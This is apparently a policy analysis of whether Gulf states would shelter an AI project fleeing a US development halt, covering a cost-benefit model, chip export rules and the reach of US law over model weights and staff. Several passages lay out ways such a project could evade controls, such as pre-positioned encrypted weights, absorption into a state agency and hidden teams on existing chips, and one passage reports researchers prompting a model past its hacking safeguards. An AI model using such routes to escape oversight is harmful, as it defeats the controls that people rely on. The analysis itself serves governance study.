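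*Delay* means giving no answer for as long as possible. Tran compares it to a financial option, because waiting keeps every choice open, while an early commitment may be impossible to reverse. In Tran's main example, South Korea avoided choosing a side after the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022. It obtained American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep equipping their Chinese factories, which gave both companies time to adjust. The US government could still withdraw the waivers, and in mid-2025 American officials signalled that they might.

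South Korea had more to bargain with than the Gulf does. According to Tran, it produces over 60 percent of the world's memory chips, which AI companies cannot do without, whereas the Gulf mainly offers money, land and electricity. Delay would also hurt a Gulf host more. Researchers would gradually go home, the model would fall behind any rival projects still running, and another country might accept the team. If American intelligence learned of the talks before the ruler disclosed them, he would seem to have been hiding them.

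The three monarchies' different habits might decide how each would bargain. Al-Jufairi describes Qatar as restrained and anxious to reassure its allies, Saudi Arabia as willing to accept friction with the United States for better terms, and the UAE as diversified and quick to adjust. On that basis, Qatar would probably report the offer quietly, Saudi Arabia would state its terms, and the UAE would look for a version the Americans could tolerate. However, an article for the Alexander Hamilton Society, an American foreign policy group, describes Saudi Arabia as defending the existing order and Abu Dhabi as wanting to reshape it. Because experts disagree this much, their descriptions are a weak guide to how any of the three would answer such an offer.

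Al-Jufairi supports hedging but warns that it backfires when used as "coercive signaling", because the United States may respond by demanding that a country take sides. He lists AI infrastructure among the subjects that concern the United States most. Hinting that a ruler might shelter a banned AI project would be about the most coercive signal possible on that subject. If the ruler bargained at all, he would do better to present himself as an ally who wants something in return for his help than as a potential host.

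### A small model of the choice

The three answers can be compared with five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the project succeeds in the host country.
- *V* is what success would be worth to the host.
- *q* is the chance that the United States punishes the host.
- *C* is what the punishment would cost.
- *B* is the concession that the United States would give for a refusal.

Refusing without asking for anything counts as zero. Hosting then beats refusing if

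*p × V > q × C*

and bargaining beats hosting if

*B > p × V − q × C*.

Any concession above zero also makes bargaining better than a plain refusal.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real values. Let 100 points stand for everything the host gets from the United States, including chips, protection and finance, and suppose that punishment would take all of it away. Success has a 20 percent chance and would be worth 150 points. The chance of punishment is 60 percent, and the US government would reward a refusal with benefits worth 10 points.

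The expected gain from hosting is 0.2 × 150, or 30 points, and the expected loss is 0.6 × 100, or 60 points. The ruler therefore loses an average of 30 points by hosting, and his best choice is to bargain. Hosting would break even with a plain refusal if the project's chance of success were 60 ÷ 150, or 40 percent, but that chance would have to be about 47 percent if the American concession were also available.

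| Case | Change from the starting case | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net value of hosting | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | None | 30 | 60 | −30 | Bargain |
| Decisive prize | Success is worth 1,000 | 200 | 60 | +140 | Host |
| Decisive prize, five years away | Success is worth 1,000 but comes late | 39 | 60 | −21 | Bargain |
| Doubted threat | Chance of punishment is 10 percent | 30 | 10 | +20 | Host |

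*When the ruler thinks the prize is decisive*, he has reason to host even if success is unlikely. If success is worth 1,000 points, a 6 percent chance of it is enough to make hosting better than refusing. At the original 20 percent, the US government would have to offer more than 140 points to buy a refusal, which is more than it already provides. Even the certain loss of everything it provides would not deter him. It would have to threaten a certain loss of more than 200 points, so it would have to add active harm, such as sanctions or sabotage, to the withdrawal of help. American officials who also thought the prize decisive might well do that.

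*Time* works strongly against the host, because punishment can begin in the first week, before the project could succeed. Suppose each year of waiting carries a 20 percent chance that the project collapses or loses its advantage because the halt ends, and the ruler values a result 10 percent less for each year it is delayed. The expected gain shrinks each year to 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, of its previous value. A five-year delay reduces the expected value of the decisive prize from 200 points to 39, and hosting is no longer worthwhile. The break-even delay is about three years and eight months. A host could limit the damage by expelling the project early, but only if the United States then restored what it had taken away.

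*Doubt about American threats* can make hosting the best choice, even for a ruler with no special faith in AI. If success is worth the original 150 points, hosting beats a plain refusal when the chance of punishment is below 30 percent, and beats the 10-point bargain when it is below 20 percent. A ruler who believed Sacks's warning about driving the Gulf towards China might put the chance that low. Secrecy would also lower the chance while it lasted, but a small hidden team would be less likely to produce anything valuable.

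The model also shows a problem with asking a price for refusing. In the starting case the ruler loses by hosting, so he would refuse even if nobody paid him, and American officials who knew his estimates would offer nothing. He can charge for a refusal only if they are unsure what he believes. A reputation for expecting superhuman AI soon, such as Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly has, would help him. In the decisive case his threat to host is real, but the price is more than the US government can easily pay. Conditions for a bargain are best between those two cases, where hosting is close to worthwhile.

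The ruler could also sell the United States information about the offer, which would be more useful than a refusal. American officials would want to know who made the offer, where copies of the weights are and which other governments the team has approached. Paying for this help makes sense even if they are certain that he would never have hosted the project. But if word got out that the United States paid well for rejected projects, other governments would have a reason to invite offers.

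A sale for ten points' worth of chips would also leave a Gulf state an AI middle power, which *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines as a place that hosts no developer of leading models but still has some influence over how companies use them. Taking in the project would lift the state out of that group, at least for a while.

### What the inputs depend on

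The project's chance of success depends mostly on whether it can get chips and keep them running, and on how far US law can reach its staff and model weights. The harm from punishment depends on how much military protection and access to Western markets the host would lose. How Gulf rulers responded to past US objections is the best evidence of how seriously they take American threats and what they can get for giving way. The kind of halt affects several of these factors. If allies joined it, more governments could punish the host, and if China joined, the host would lose its main alternative supplier.

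A single figure for punishment is a simplification, because the US government could start by delaying a licence and escalate depending on how the host reacted. An average also doesn't reflect how the risk would feel to a small country. A ruler facing a 60 percent chance of losing his protector might not care that the average loss was only 60 points.

The ruler's interest also differs from the country's. Fiker Institute (2026) uses the term "omnibalancing" for the way Gulf governments choose foreign partners partly to guard against political instability at home. A ruler who put his own position first might refuse a project that was good for the country if a break with the United States would embolden his rivals. He might also accept a bad one if he expected it to give him better surveillance tools.

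In the model, success counts as a gain, which supporters of a halt would dispute. If the ruler in the decisive case came to believe that two in five successes would turn into disasters as large as the hoped-for gain, the average value of success would fall from 1,000 points to 200 and the expected gain to 40, too little to justify hosting. Fear of the technology could deter him as much as an American threat. But refusing protects him from such a disaster only if nobody else hosts the project.

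Refusing is worth less than zero to the ruler if the project then goes to a rival neighbour. Suppose that in the starting case he sees an even chance of this, and that he would count a rival's success as a loss of 150 points. Refusing would then be worth minus 15 points on average, which halves the gap between refusing and hosting. Competition may also reduce what he can ask for in return for refusing. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* notes that the UAE and Saudi Arabia build data centres in parallel instead of coordinating their purchases, as they have periodically done with oil, and that this weakens their bargaining position with technology suppliers. But the US government gains little from two refusals if the third monarchy says yes, so the last ruler to promise a refusal could ask for the most.

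## Whether the project could get and keep enough chips

The project's chance of success in the Gulf depends first on whether it has enough processors when it arrives and can keep them running after the United States objects. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules, controls the supply. BIS treats the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia quite differently.

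### The UAE's approved list

BIS relaxed its rules for the UAE in July 2026, but it did not free the trade in chips. Under the new rule, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a seller still needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE, and a holder still needs one to pass them to somebody else inside the country. The requirement falls away only when the recipient and every end user (whoever finally uses the chips) are approved entities, meaning that BIS has put them on a list. The list has three parts:

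- UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces. State-owned companies do not count as agencies, and neither do an agency's contractors or the recipients of its grants.
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Only G42 and Core42 have an end date. The list includes Amazon and Google but not Anthropic, which rents much of its computing capacity from them.

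Under the published text, G42's approval ends on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. Lawyers' summaries disagree about this. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives 10 April 2027. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) gives 6 April but describes the approval as expiring 270 days after that date.

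The conditions for renewal are also unclear. According to the rule's introduction, G42 and Core42 must reapply if they fail to "become U.S. companies" by the deadline, but Morgan Lewis points out that BIS did not define the phrase. Under a stricter note attached to the list, the approval lapses automatically unless BIS announces otherwise. BIS could therefore end G42's licence-free access by doing nothing, perhaps even if G42 had found American owners by then.

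Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. A company that had just fled an American order would have little hope of approval. MGX is not on the list either and still has to apply for licences, though BIS has promised to look favourably on its applications.

### Which offers would fit the rule

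A team that relocated to Abu Dhabi and set up its own company would be an unlisted end user, so nobody could lawfully sell it chips without a licence. Renting would be easier, because US export rules have traditionally covered the movement of hardware and not the sale of computing time on it. A project that logged in to machines owned and run by G42 might not count as an end user. But G42 would be risking its own approval by relying on that interpretation, a few months before the approval was due to lapse.

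The list would restrict the project less if a government agency absorbed it. If a ministry hired the researchers as civil servants and took ownership of the model weights, the ministry would be the end user and could import any number of chips without a licence. The researchers could not keep their own company and work for the ministry under contract, because the rule excludes contractors. The Technology Innovation Institute, the government research centre that built the Falcon models, would be an obvious place for them to work. However, the rule does not define "agency", and BIS could argue that a research institute is not one. The founders would also have to give their company to a foreign state, which many might refuse to do.

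A *continuation* by one of the eight American companies would be the simplest case. An Emirati subsidiary of OpenAI, for example, could keep its chips and import more as long as the listing and its tie to OpenAI lasted. This would help the project only if the parent company defied the halt or the halt did not cover work abroad. If local managers broke away, their company would no longer be a subsidiary and would lose its approval.

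A purchase raises the same problem. If MGX bought the Emirati subsidiary of an American company, the subsidiary would become a state-owned company, which the approval of government agencies does not cover. If a fund instead bought the whole American company and left its headquarters in the United States, the company might stay on the list, but the halt would still apply to it.

A *secret team* would not need a new shipment, since it would use chips that someone in the country already owned. The owner would need a licence to hand them over, because the team would be an unapproved end user. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to look for diverted goods. Detection would depend partly on how much power the cluster draws, which rises with its size. Even 3,000 chips draw about nine megawatts.

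### How quickly the rules could change

An approved entity still has to obey separate US controls on end uses such as weapons of mass destruction, but none of these controls forbids training an advanced AI model as such. When a halt began, the entity could probably import chips for a fleeing project without breaking any chip rule, and the US government would have to write a new restriction to stop it.

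The US government could restrict chip exports to the Gulf within days. US law exempts export rules from the usual public consultation and waiting period. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used that exemption for the UAE rule, which took effect four days before its formal publication, and could remove a name from the list in the same way. BIS can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on that company. In 2023 the US government told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell its best AI chips to some customers in the Middle East, before any public rule required them. BIS can also suspend or revoke existing licences.

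US export controls are harder to apply to chips that are already in a data centre. Morgan Lewis describes a general prohibition on dealing with a controlled item while knowing that someone has broken, or will break, the export rules over it. Knowing includes being aware of a high probability of a violation. An engineer could therefore be liable for repairing a chip that they knew the project had obtained unlawfully. But the prohibition applies only where there is a violation, and a chip that an approved entity imported lawfully before the halt would not involve one unless the US government changed the rules on its use.

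Guidance from May 2026 suggests that BIS believes it could make such a change. The guidance covered chips for companies with parent companies in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) told "bona fide" data centre operators that they did not have to stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice". Holland & Knight (2026) point out that BIS did not define a bona fide operator. An American operator would almost certainly obey an order to stop. A Gulf company might ignore it if its ruler had already decided to defy the halt.

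### The dispute over oversight

Critics and defenders of the UAE rule disagree about how much the US government can still see. Critics in Just Security argue that the government gave up its main means of control when it stopped requiring licences for G42, because the licences contained the security conditions. They warn that G42 could now buy millions of chips and host leading models, while US officials have less visibility and less legal authority to protect the models' weights from theft.

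Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argues instead that the change improves security, and he has called some commentary on it "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). In addition to the US monitoring of its clusters, G42 has a compliance system of its own design, the Regulated Technology Environment, which received approval under Commerce Department guidelines, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*.

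The rule's text supports the critics on one narrow point, since G42's entry on the list has no security conditions. G42 still has a strong reason to keep its safeguards until April, because BIS will decide whether to renew its approval. Government agencies have no such deadline, and the rule does not require them to report how they use their chips. If the critics are right about a gap in oversight, a project could exploit it more easily inside an Emirati agency than inside G42.

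### Qatar and Saudi Arabia

Exports of advanced chips to Qatar and Saudi Arabia still need licences. On 23 November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) Up to 100,000 of the chips may go to Qai, and the other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate.

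The deal sets security requirements for physical and remote access to the chips, along with "know your customer" requirements, which generally oblige a supplier to establish who its customers are. BIS will monitor compliance. Qai could hardly rent capacity to a fleeing project under those terms. It would have to deceive US inspectors to hide the project, and disclosing it would probably end the deliveries.

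Saudi Arabia has much less. In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised Saudi Arabia's Humain and the UAE's G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. That was less than 6 percent of the 600,000 Nvidia chips Humain had said earlier that day it planned to buy, and no larger Saudi approval appears to have followed.

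According to Al Majalla's *Buying a brain*, the two governments negotiated over where Humain would store those chips, who would have access to them and which network they would connect to. The US side ruled out Chinese equipment in the data centres.

Humain's plans already exceed its approval. TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2025) describes a first cluster of about 18,000 GB300s that Humain is to launch with xAI. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that an expansion Humain announced with Nvidia in October 2026 would add 6,000 Blackwell chips in 14 megawatts, followed in mid-2027 by about 21,000 of the newer Vera Rubin chips in 70 megawatts. With the xAI cluster, this would bring the total to about 45,000 chips, so the Rubin phase would probably need another US approval.

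Saudi Arabia is building power connections faster than it is buying chips. *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that a state infrastructure fund agreed in November 2026 to lend Humain up to $667 million. Up to $293 million is for chips that will use about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million is for substations and power lines that could eventually serve a gigawatt. The loans make up just over half of the nonbinding $1.2 billion package from January. A fleeing project might therefore find plenty of power in Saudi Arabia but no chips to use it.

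Both neighbours may ask for the UAE's terms. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if the United States upgrades other Gulf states. If a Saudi list had the same exemption for government agencies, a project absorbed by a Saudi ministry could get chips the same way.

### What the allotments amount to

Humain's plan gives a way to convert chips into electricity. If 27,000 chips need 84 megawatts, each one needs about 3.1 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment:

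*power in megawatts = number of chips × 84 ÷ 27,000*

This ratio may be too low for the newest chips. *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* (James, 2026) describes a 140-megawatt Japanese site with 27,500 Rubin chips, or 5.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the same number of chips would need about 60 percent more power.

A rough estimate of training speed is also possible. A Blackwell chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used in training. If a large training run achieves 40 percent of that, each chip contributes about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and leading models have since gone well beyond that. The time that a cluster of *n* chips needs for a run of that size is

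*time in seconds = 10²⁶ ÷ (n × 10¹⁵)*.

For comparison, the table includes a one-gigawatt site, a little smaller than the Stargate campus that OpenAI and its partners planned in Abilene, Texas. The table's figures are based on Blackwell performance for all the chips, which understates what the Rubin chips can do.

| Allotment or plan | Chips | Power (megawatts) | Days for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
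| Humain's own share of the October 2026 plan | 12,000 | 34 (announced) | 96 |
| Humain or G42, approved in November 2025 | 35,000 each | 109 | 33 |
| Qai, through 2028 | 100,000 | 311 | 12 |
| G42's reported share of the UAE agreement | 100,000 a year | 311 | 12 |
| Amazon's planned site in Riyadh | 150,000 | 467 | 8 |
| American-run sites in Qatar, through 2028 | 200,000 | 622 | 6 |
| American firms' reported share in the UAE | 400,000 a year | 1,244 | 3 |
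| One-gigawatt training site | 321,000 | 1,000 | 4 |

Humain's own share is the 12,000 chips left after the 50 megawatts for its unnamed American customer. A team using them for nothing else could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about three months. A run of that size could improve an existing model or train a modest new one. The 35,000 chips approved for Humain or G42 would fill 11 percent of the gigawatt site. Qai's whole allotment, which may not arrive until 2028, would fill less than a third. Only the allotment for American firms in the UAE is larger than the gigawatt site, and under the reported agreement it would take most of a year to fill a site of that size.

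Leading companies also have several such sites, and they use many of their chips to run experiments and serve customers. A Gulf project would start well behind them. But if the halt kept them from training new models, the project would only have to outpace developers not covered by the halt, and 100,000 chips might be enough for that.

These figures cover chips that have been approved or planned, and far fewer have arrived. Just Security found that only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42 before the July rule. If a halt came in early 2027, much of the Gulf's hardware would still be on order, and the US government could stop those deliveries without having to act inside the Gulf states.

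### Who runs the machines

American companies are due to operate most of the chips. They would have 80 percent under the reported UAE agreement and two thirds under Qatar's. TechAfrica News reports that Amazon is to deploy and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia processors in Riyadh. At Humain's ratio of power to chips, 150,000 would need 467 megawatts, as much as all Saudi data centres had in early 2026.

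Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) describes other Amazon work in Saudi Arabia, including joint work on Humain's Arabic model and a marketplace of AI agents for government services, and a plan to train 100,000 Saudis in cloud computing and AI. Saudi Arabia would put all of these projects at risk if it seized the Amazon site.

xAI would be the most natural company to continue its work in Saudi Arabia. Its agreement with Humain is for a network of data centres whose main site would have at least 500 megawatts, enough for about 160,000 chips at Humain's ratio of chips to power. The companies mean to train future versions of xAI's Grok model there as well as run existing ones. The network would be xAI's first large deployment outside the United States, so the company might already have a suitable site abroad when a halt began. But the chips would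 still need US licences, and xAI would have to defy its home government.

Gulf rulers have more freedom at sites their states own. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that Humain and DataVolt, a Saudi data centre company, have begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea coast. But Humain needs outside customers to fill the campus. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports that the first is Nebius, an Amsterdam-based cloud company. Abu Dhabi has some of this freedom at Stargate UAE, which G42 owns.

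A ruler could easily send police to seize an American-run site for the project to use. But the operator's staff could lock the accounts and delete the encryption keys from abroad within minutes. The host's engineers would then have to erase the machines and install new software, which might take weeks or months on a large cluster. They could do it much faster if the operator's local staff helped.

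### What the United States could switch off or withhold

The US government probably could not switch off a cluster that a Gulf company owned and ran. Nvidia stated in 2025 that its chips have no kill switch, and an ordinary data centre chip works without contacting the manufacturer. An American company that runs a cloud service, however, can cut off a customer at once. To survive a break with the United States, the project would therefore need its own copy of every program it used, on machines that did not depend on an American cloud.

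Losing access to spare parts would damage the project gradually. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, faults in the processors or their main memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, the number of faults in a year would equal about 9 percent of the number of chips. Many such faults need only a restart. But if each one destroyed a chip and no replacements came, a cluster of 35,000 would shrink to about 26,000 after three years. Network switches and cooling pumps fail as well. The host could stock up on parts before the break or strip some machines to repair others.

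The host would also miss out on new generations of chips. Nvidia releases a better one every year or two, so a cluster that lost a quarter of its processors over three years might fall further behind because its chips were outdated than because it had fewer of them. A skilled team could keep using old versions of Nvidia's software, but it would have to fix bugs and security holes itself.

American suppliers may already be growing more careful. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, interviewed Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left the company in November 2026. Winter-Levy expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but to focus more on compliance, including checks on end use. Such checks would make it harder for G42 or Humain to hide a new tenant.

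The US government could also act against G42's property abroad. Middle East AI News lists G42 computing sites in California, Minnesota, Texas, New York and France. An order freezing the American sites would hurt G42 immediately, long before a lack of spare parts in Abu Dhabi would.

### New rules on remote use

On 19 November 2026, BIS began to regulate remote access to chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments (BIS, 2026).

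An American or European project would fall outside the rule. But a host that offered Chinese companies time on its cluster in return for political support would need a licence for the chips. Approved entities in the UAE would probably need one too, because their approval does not override controls on end use. The rule seems to answer one of the critics' complaints about the July change, that it had removed the limits on Chinese remote access.

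The rule is also a precedent for controlling the sale of computing time. BIS could write a similar rule requiring a licence for chips in any data centre that serves a project under a halt. BIS filed the November rule for public inspection only three days before the rule took effect.

Hancock reports that members of Congress were pressing in November to add several bills tightening export controls to the annual defence act. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have a way of checking their location. This would make it harder to move chips to a hidden site, but it would not reveal who was using chips that had not been moved. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review some chip sales to countries such as China, and the MATCH Act targets sales of chipmaking equipment to China. An expert quoted by Hancock thought that Congress had little direct power over export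 controls, because the executive branch grants the licences. In a crisis over a fleeing project, the president's decision would therefore probably matter more than any of these bills.

### Chinese chips as a fallback

A host that lost its American supply could turn to Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. But according to SemiAnalysis, Huawei had none to spare for export in 2025. Chinese companies also still seem to want large numbers of American chips. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports licences granted between December 2025 and May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the sales are recorded as "Approved, not shipped", so the records do not prove that China received the chips. Still, buyers would have had less reason to seek so many if they could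 get all they needed from Huawei.

Those approvals might also affect how a Gulf ruler judges American threats. Four Chinese companies singled out in the congressional report are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged military backing. A ruler could reasonably wonder whether a government willing to approve chips for Chinese buyers would cut off an ally for long. He would be less reassured if the halt reflected a real fear of the technology, since the US government might then give up chip sales more readily than in a trade dispute.

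If Huawei did sell to the Gulf, the host would need roughly 110,000 Ascend 910C chips to match the 35,000 Nvidia Blackwells approved for Humain. The 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, was about a third as fast as a Blackwell. The Gulf could supply the extra electricity more easily than most places. The project's engineers would also have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, which could take months.

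Using Chinese chips would also carry legal risks. BIS warned in May 2025 that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend chips, anywhere in the world, risked breaking US export rules. Humain would break its licence terms if it put them in the data centres that hold its American chips. G42 removed its Huawei equipment to win American trust. A ruler could put the Chinese chips in separate buildings, but he would still risk losing his remaining American supply. Chinese chips would therefore be most useful to a host that had already broken with the United States. Even then, the Chinese government would have to be willing to spare them, and if it valued the project that highly, it might prefer to host the project itself.

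## How far US law follows model weights, staff and companies

US officials can stop a chip shipment at a port, but a model's weights and the people who trained it could leave for the Gulf within a day. In June 2026 the US government used export law to restrict a model for the first time, ordering Anthropic to block foreigners' access to its two newest models. This is the closest the US has come to suddenly ordering a leading AI company to stop, though Anthropic could continue training and Americans could lawfully have kept using both models.

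### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for the general public and had extra safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos went only to selected partners, who used it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found that they could prompt Fable to point out flaws in software and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models already on sale could do the same. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) relays the government's side from David Sacks, who had by then left the White House. Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

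At 5:21 on a Friday evening, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, imposing a licence requirement that took effect at once. The order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. They were down by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank.

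Lutnick relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June he let a list of trusted partners and "their foreign national employees" use Mythos again, according to the second letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for reimposing it and offered no hearing or appeal.

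No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Anthropic had called the order a misunderstanding but obeyed it within hours. It had little choice, since it had American offices and investors and was preparing a stock market listing. A project that meant to flee would have to copy its weights before such an order arrived, or commit a crime by copying them afterwards.

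### How the letter worked

The order rested on several legal steps:

1. *The item.* US export rules cover American goods, software and technology anywhere in the world, but most items need no licence for most countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* describes an exception for 18 allies and partners, none of them in the Gulf. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, so no standing control on weights replaced it.
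2. *The letter.* Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was new.
3. *The grounds.* Lutnick cited a rule against diversion to military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia. He also cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.
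4. *The forbidden acts.* Anthropic now needed a licence to send the models abroad, to send them on from one foreign country to another, or to transfer them within one. It also needed one for a deemed export, which is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States.
5. *The penalty.* In a court filing in another case, the Justice Department describes the offence as wilfully breaking an export rule, or attempting, conspiring or causing someone else to do so. An individual faces up to 20 years in prison.

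The weakest step is treating the use of a model as an export, because a customer who asks it a question receives only the answer, not the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of software as outside its rules. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* describes a bill, passed by the House in January 2026, that would let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have that power.

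Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely answer that access could amount to a slow transfer of the technology through distillation, in which a user puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the replies. The essay finds this unconvincing because engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code, with effort, from the version that a computer runs, and the rules expressly exclude that version from deemed exports. The rule on remote computing that BIS released in November 2026 avoids this problem because its licence requirement, as described by Morrison Foerster, applies to the chips in the data centre.

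### Sending the weights to the Gulf

Most of these doubts concern people who use a model remotely, so they would not help a project that wanted to send the weights themselves to Abu Dhabi, Riyadh or Doha. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology, and according to the Harvard Law Review, handing them over is probably a release.

Commerce would have more trouble establishing its legal grounds. The military intelligence rule does not name the Gulf monarchies, so officials would have to argue that the weights might pass through the Gulf to China or Russia, or else rely on the emerging technology power alone. Four members of Congress asked in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether Commerce had skipped the consultation that Congress requires before the department uses that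 power. A project might also argue that its weights are speech, a question Vagle considers unsettled in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026). A judge might accept one of these arguments, but the project would have to keep its weights in the United States until the ruling, or move them earlier and risk losing the case.

If the project copied its weights to the Gulf before any order, it would probably break no export rule. But the copy would still count as American technology, and a later order could forbid an in-country transfer. The rules define this as a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. An American company with weights in its own Abu Dhabi data centre could then not lawfully give them to G42 or sell them to MGX. Switching the model from answering customers to training a successor might also count as a new end use. Keeping it running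 as before would not, so a *continuation* is the least exposed to export law, although the halt would still bind an American parent company.

Under existing rules, sending a securely encrypted file to most countries is not an export as long as nobody abroad can decrypt it. A company could therefore keep an encrypted backup of its model weights in the Gulf for years without a licence. If a halt were then ordered, the offence would be sending the key, which is short enough to read out over the phone.

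An improved version of the project's old model would contain American technology, but a new model trained from scratch in Abu Dhabi would not be American merely because Americans had worked on it. The abandoned 2025 rule would have applied US controls to some such models because their weights were produced with advanced American-designed chips. A future administration could revive that approach, and for now nearly every large training run in the Gulf would depend on those chips.

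A project could also avoid the controls by publishing its weights, because US export rules generally do not cover published technology. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Publishing before a halt would spare the project's future host much legal risk, but every rival would then have the same model, so the host would gain only the team.

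US officials would probably know about the model in advance. An executive order of 2 June 2026 sets out what it describes as a voluntary arrangement, under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access before a release. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) questions how voluntary this is after the Anthropic case. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the administration finalised the details in August but did not publish them. Officials could learn from early access which models mattered most, but not whether someone had already copied one.

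### What staff may do abroad

Deemed exports matter most to the researchers, many of whom are not American. The rules treat releasing technology to a foreign employee in San Francisco as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence, but they exempt US permanent residents. The June order barred Anthropic's other foreign staff from the two models for two weeks, until the letter of 26 June exempted them for Mythos. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights could shut out some of the people needed to fix the problem and, over time, make it hard for American companies to hire foreigners at all.

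Barring foreign researchers from working on a model could help a Gulf state recruit them. They would have little work left in California and could leave without breaking any law. Export rules do not cover their general skill and experience, but can cover unpublished code and technical notes, which usually also belong to the employer. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for copying confidential files about the company's AI systems to benefit China. A breakaway team that took its employer's files to a Gulf government could face the same charge.

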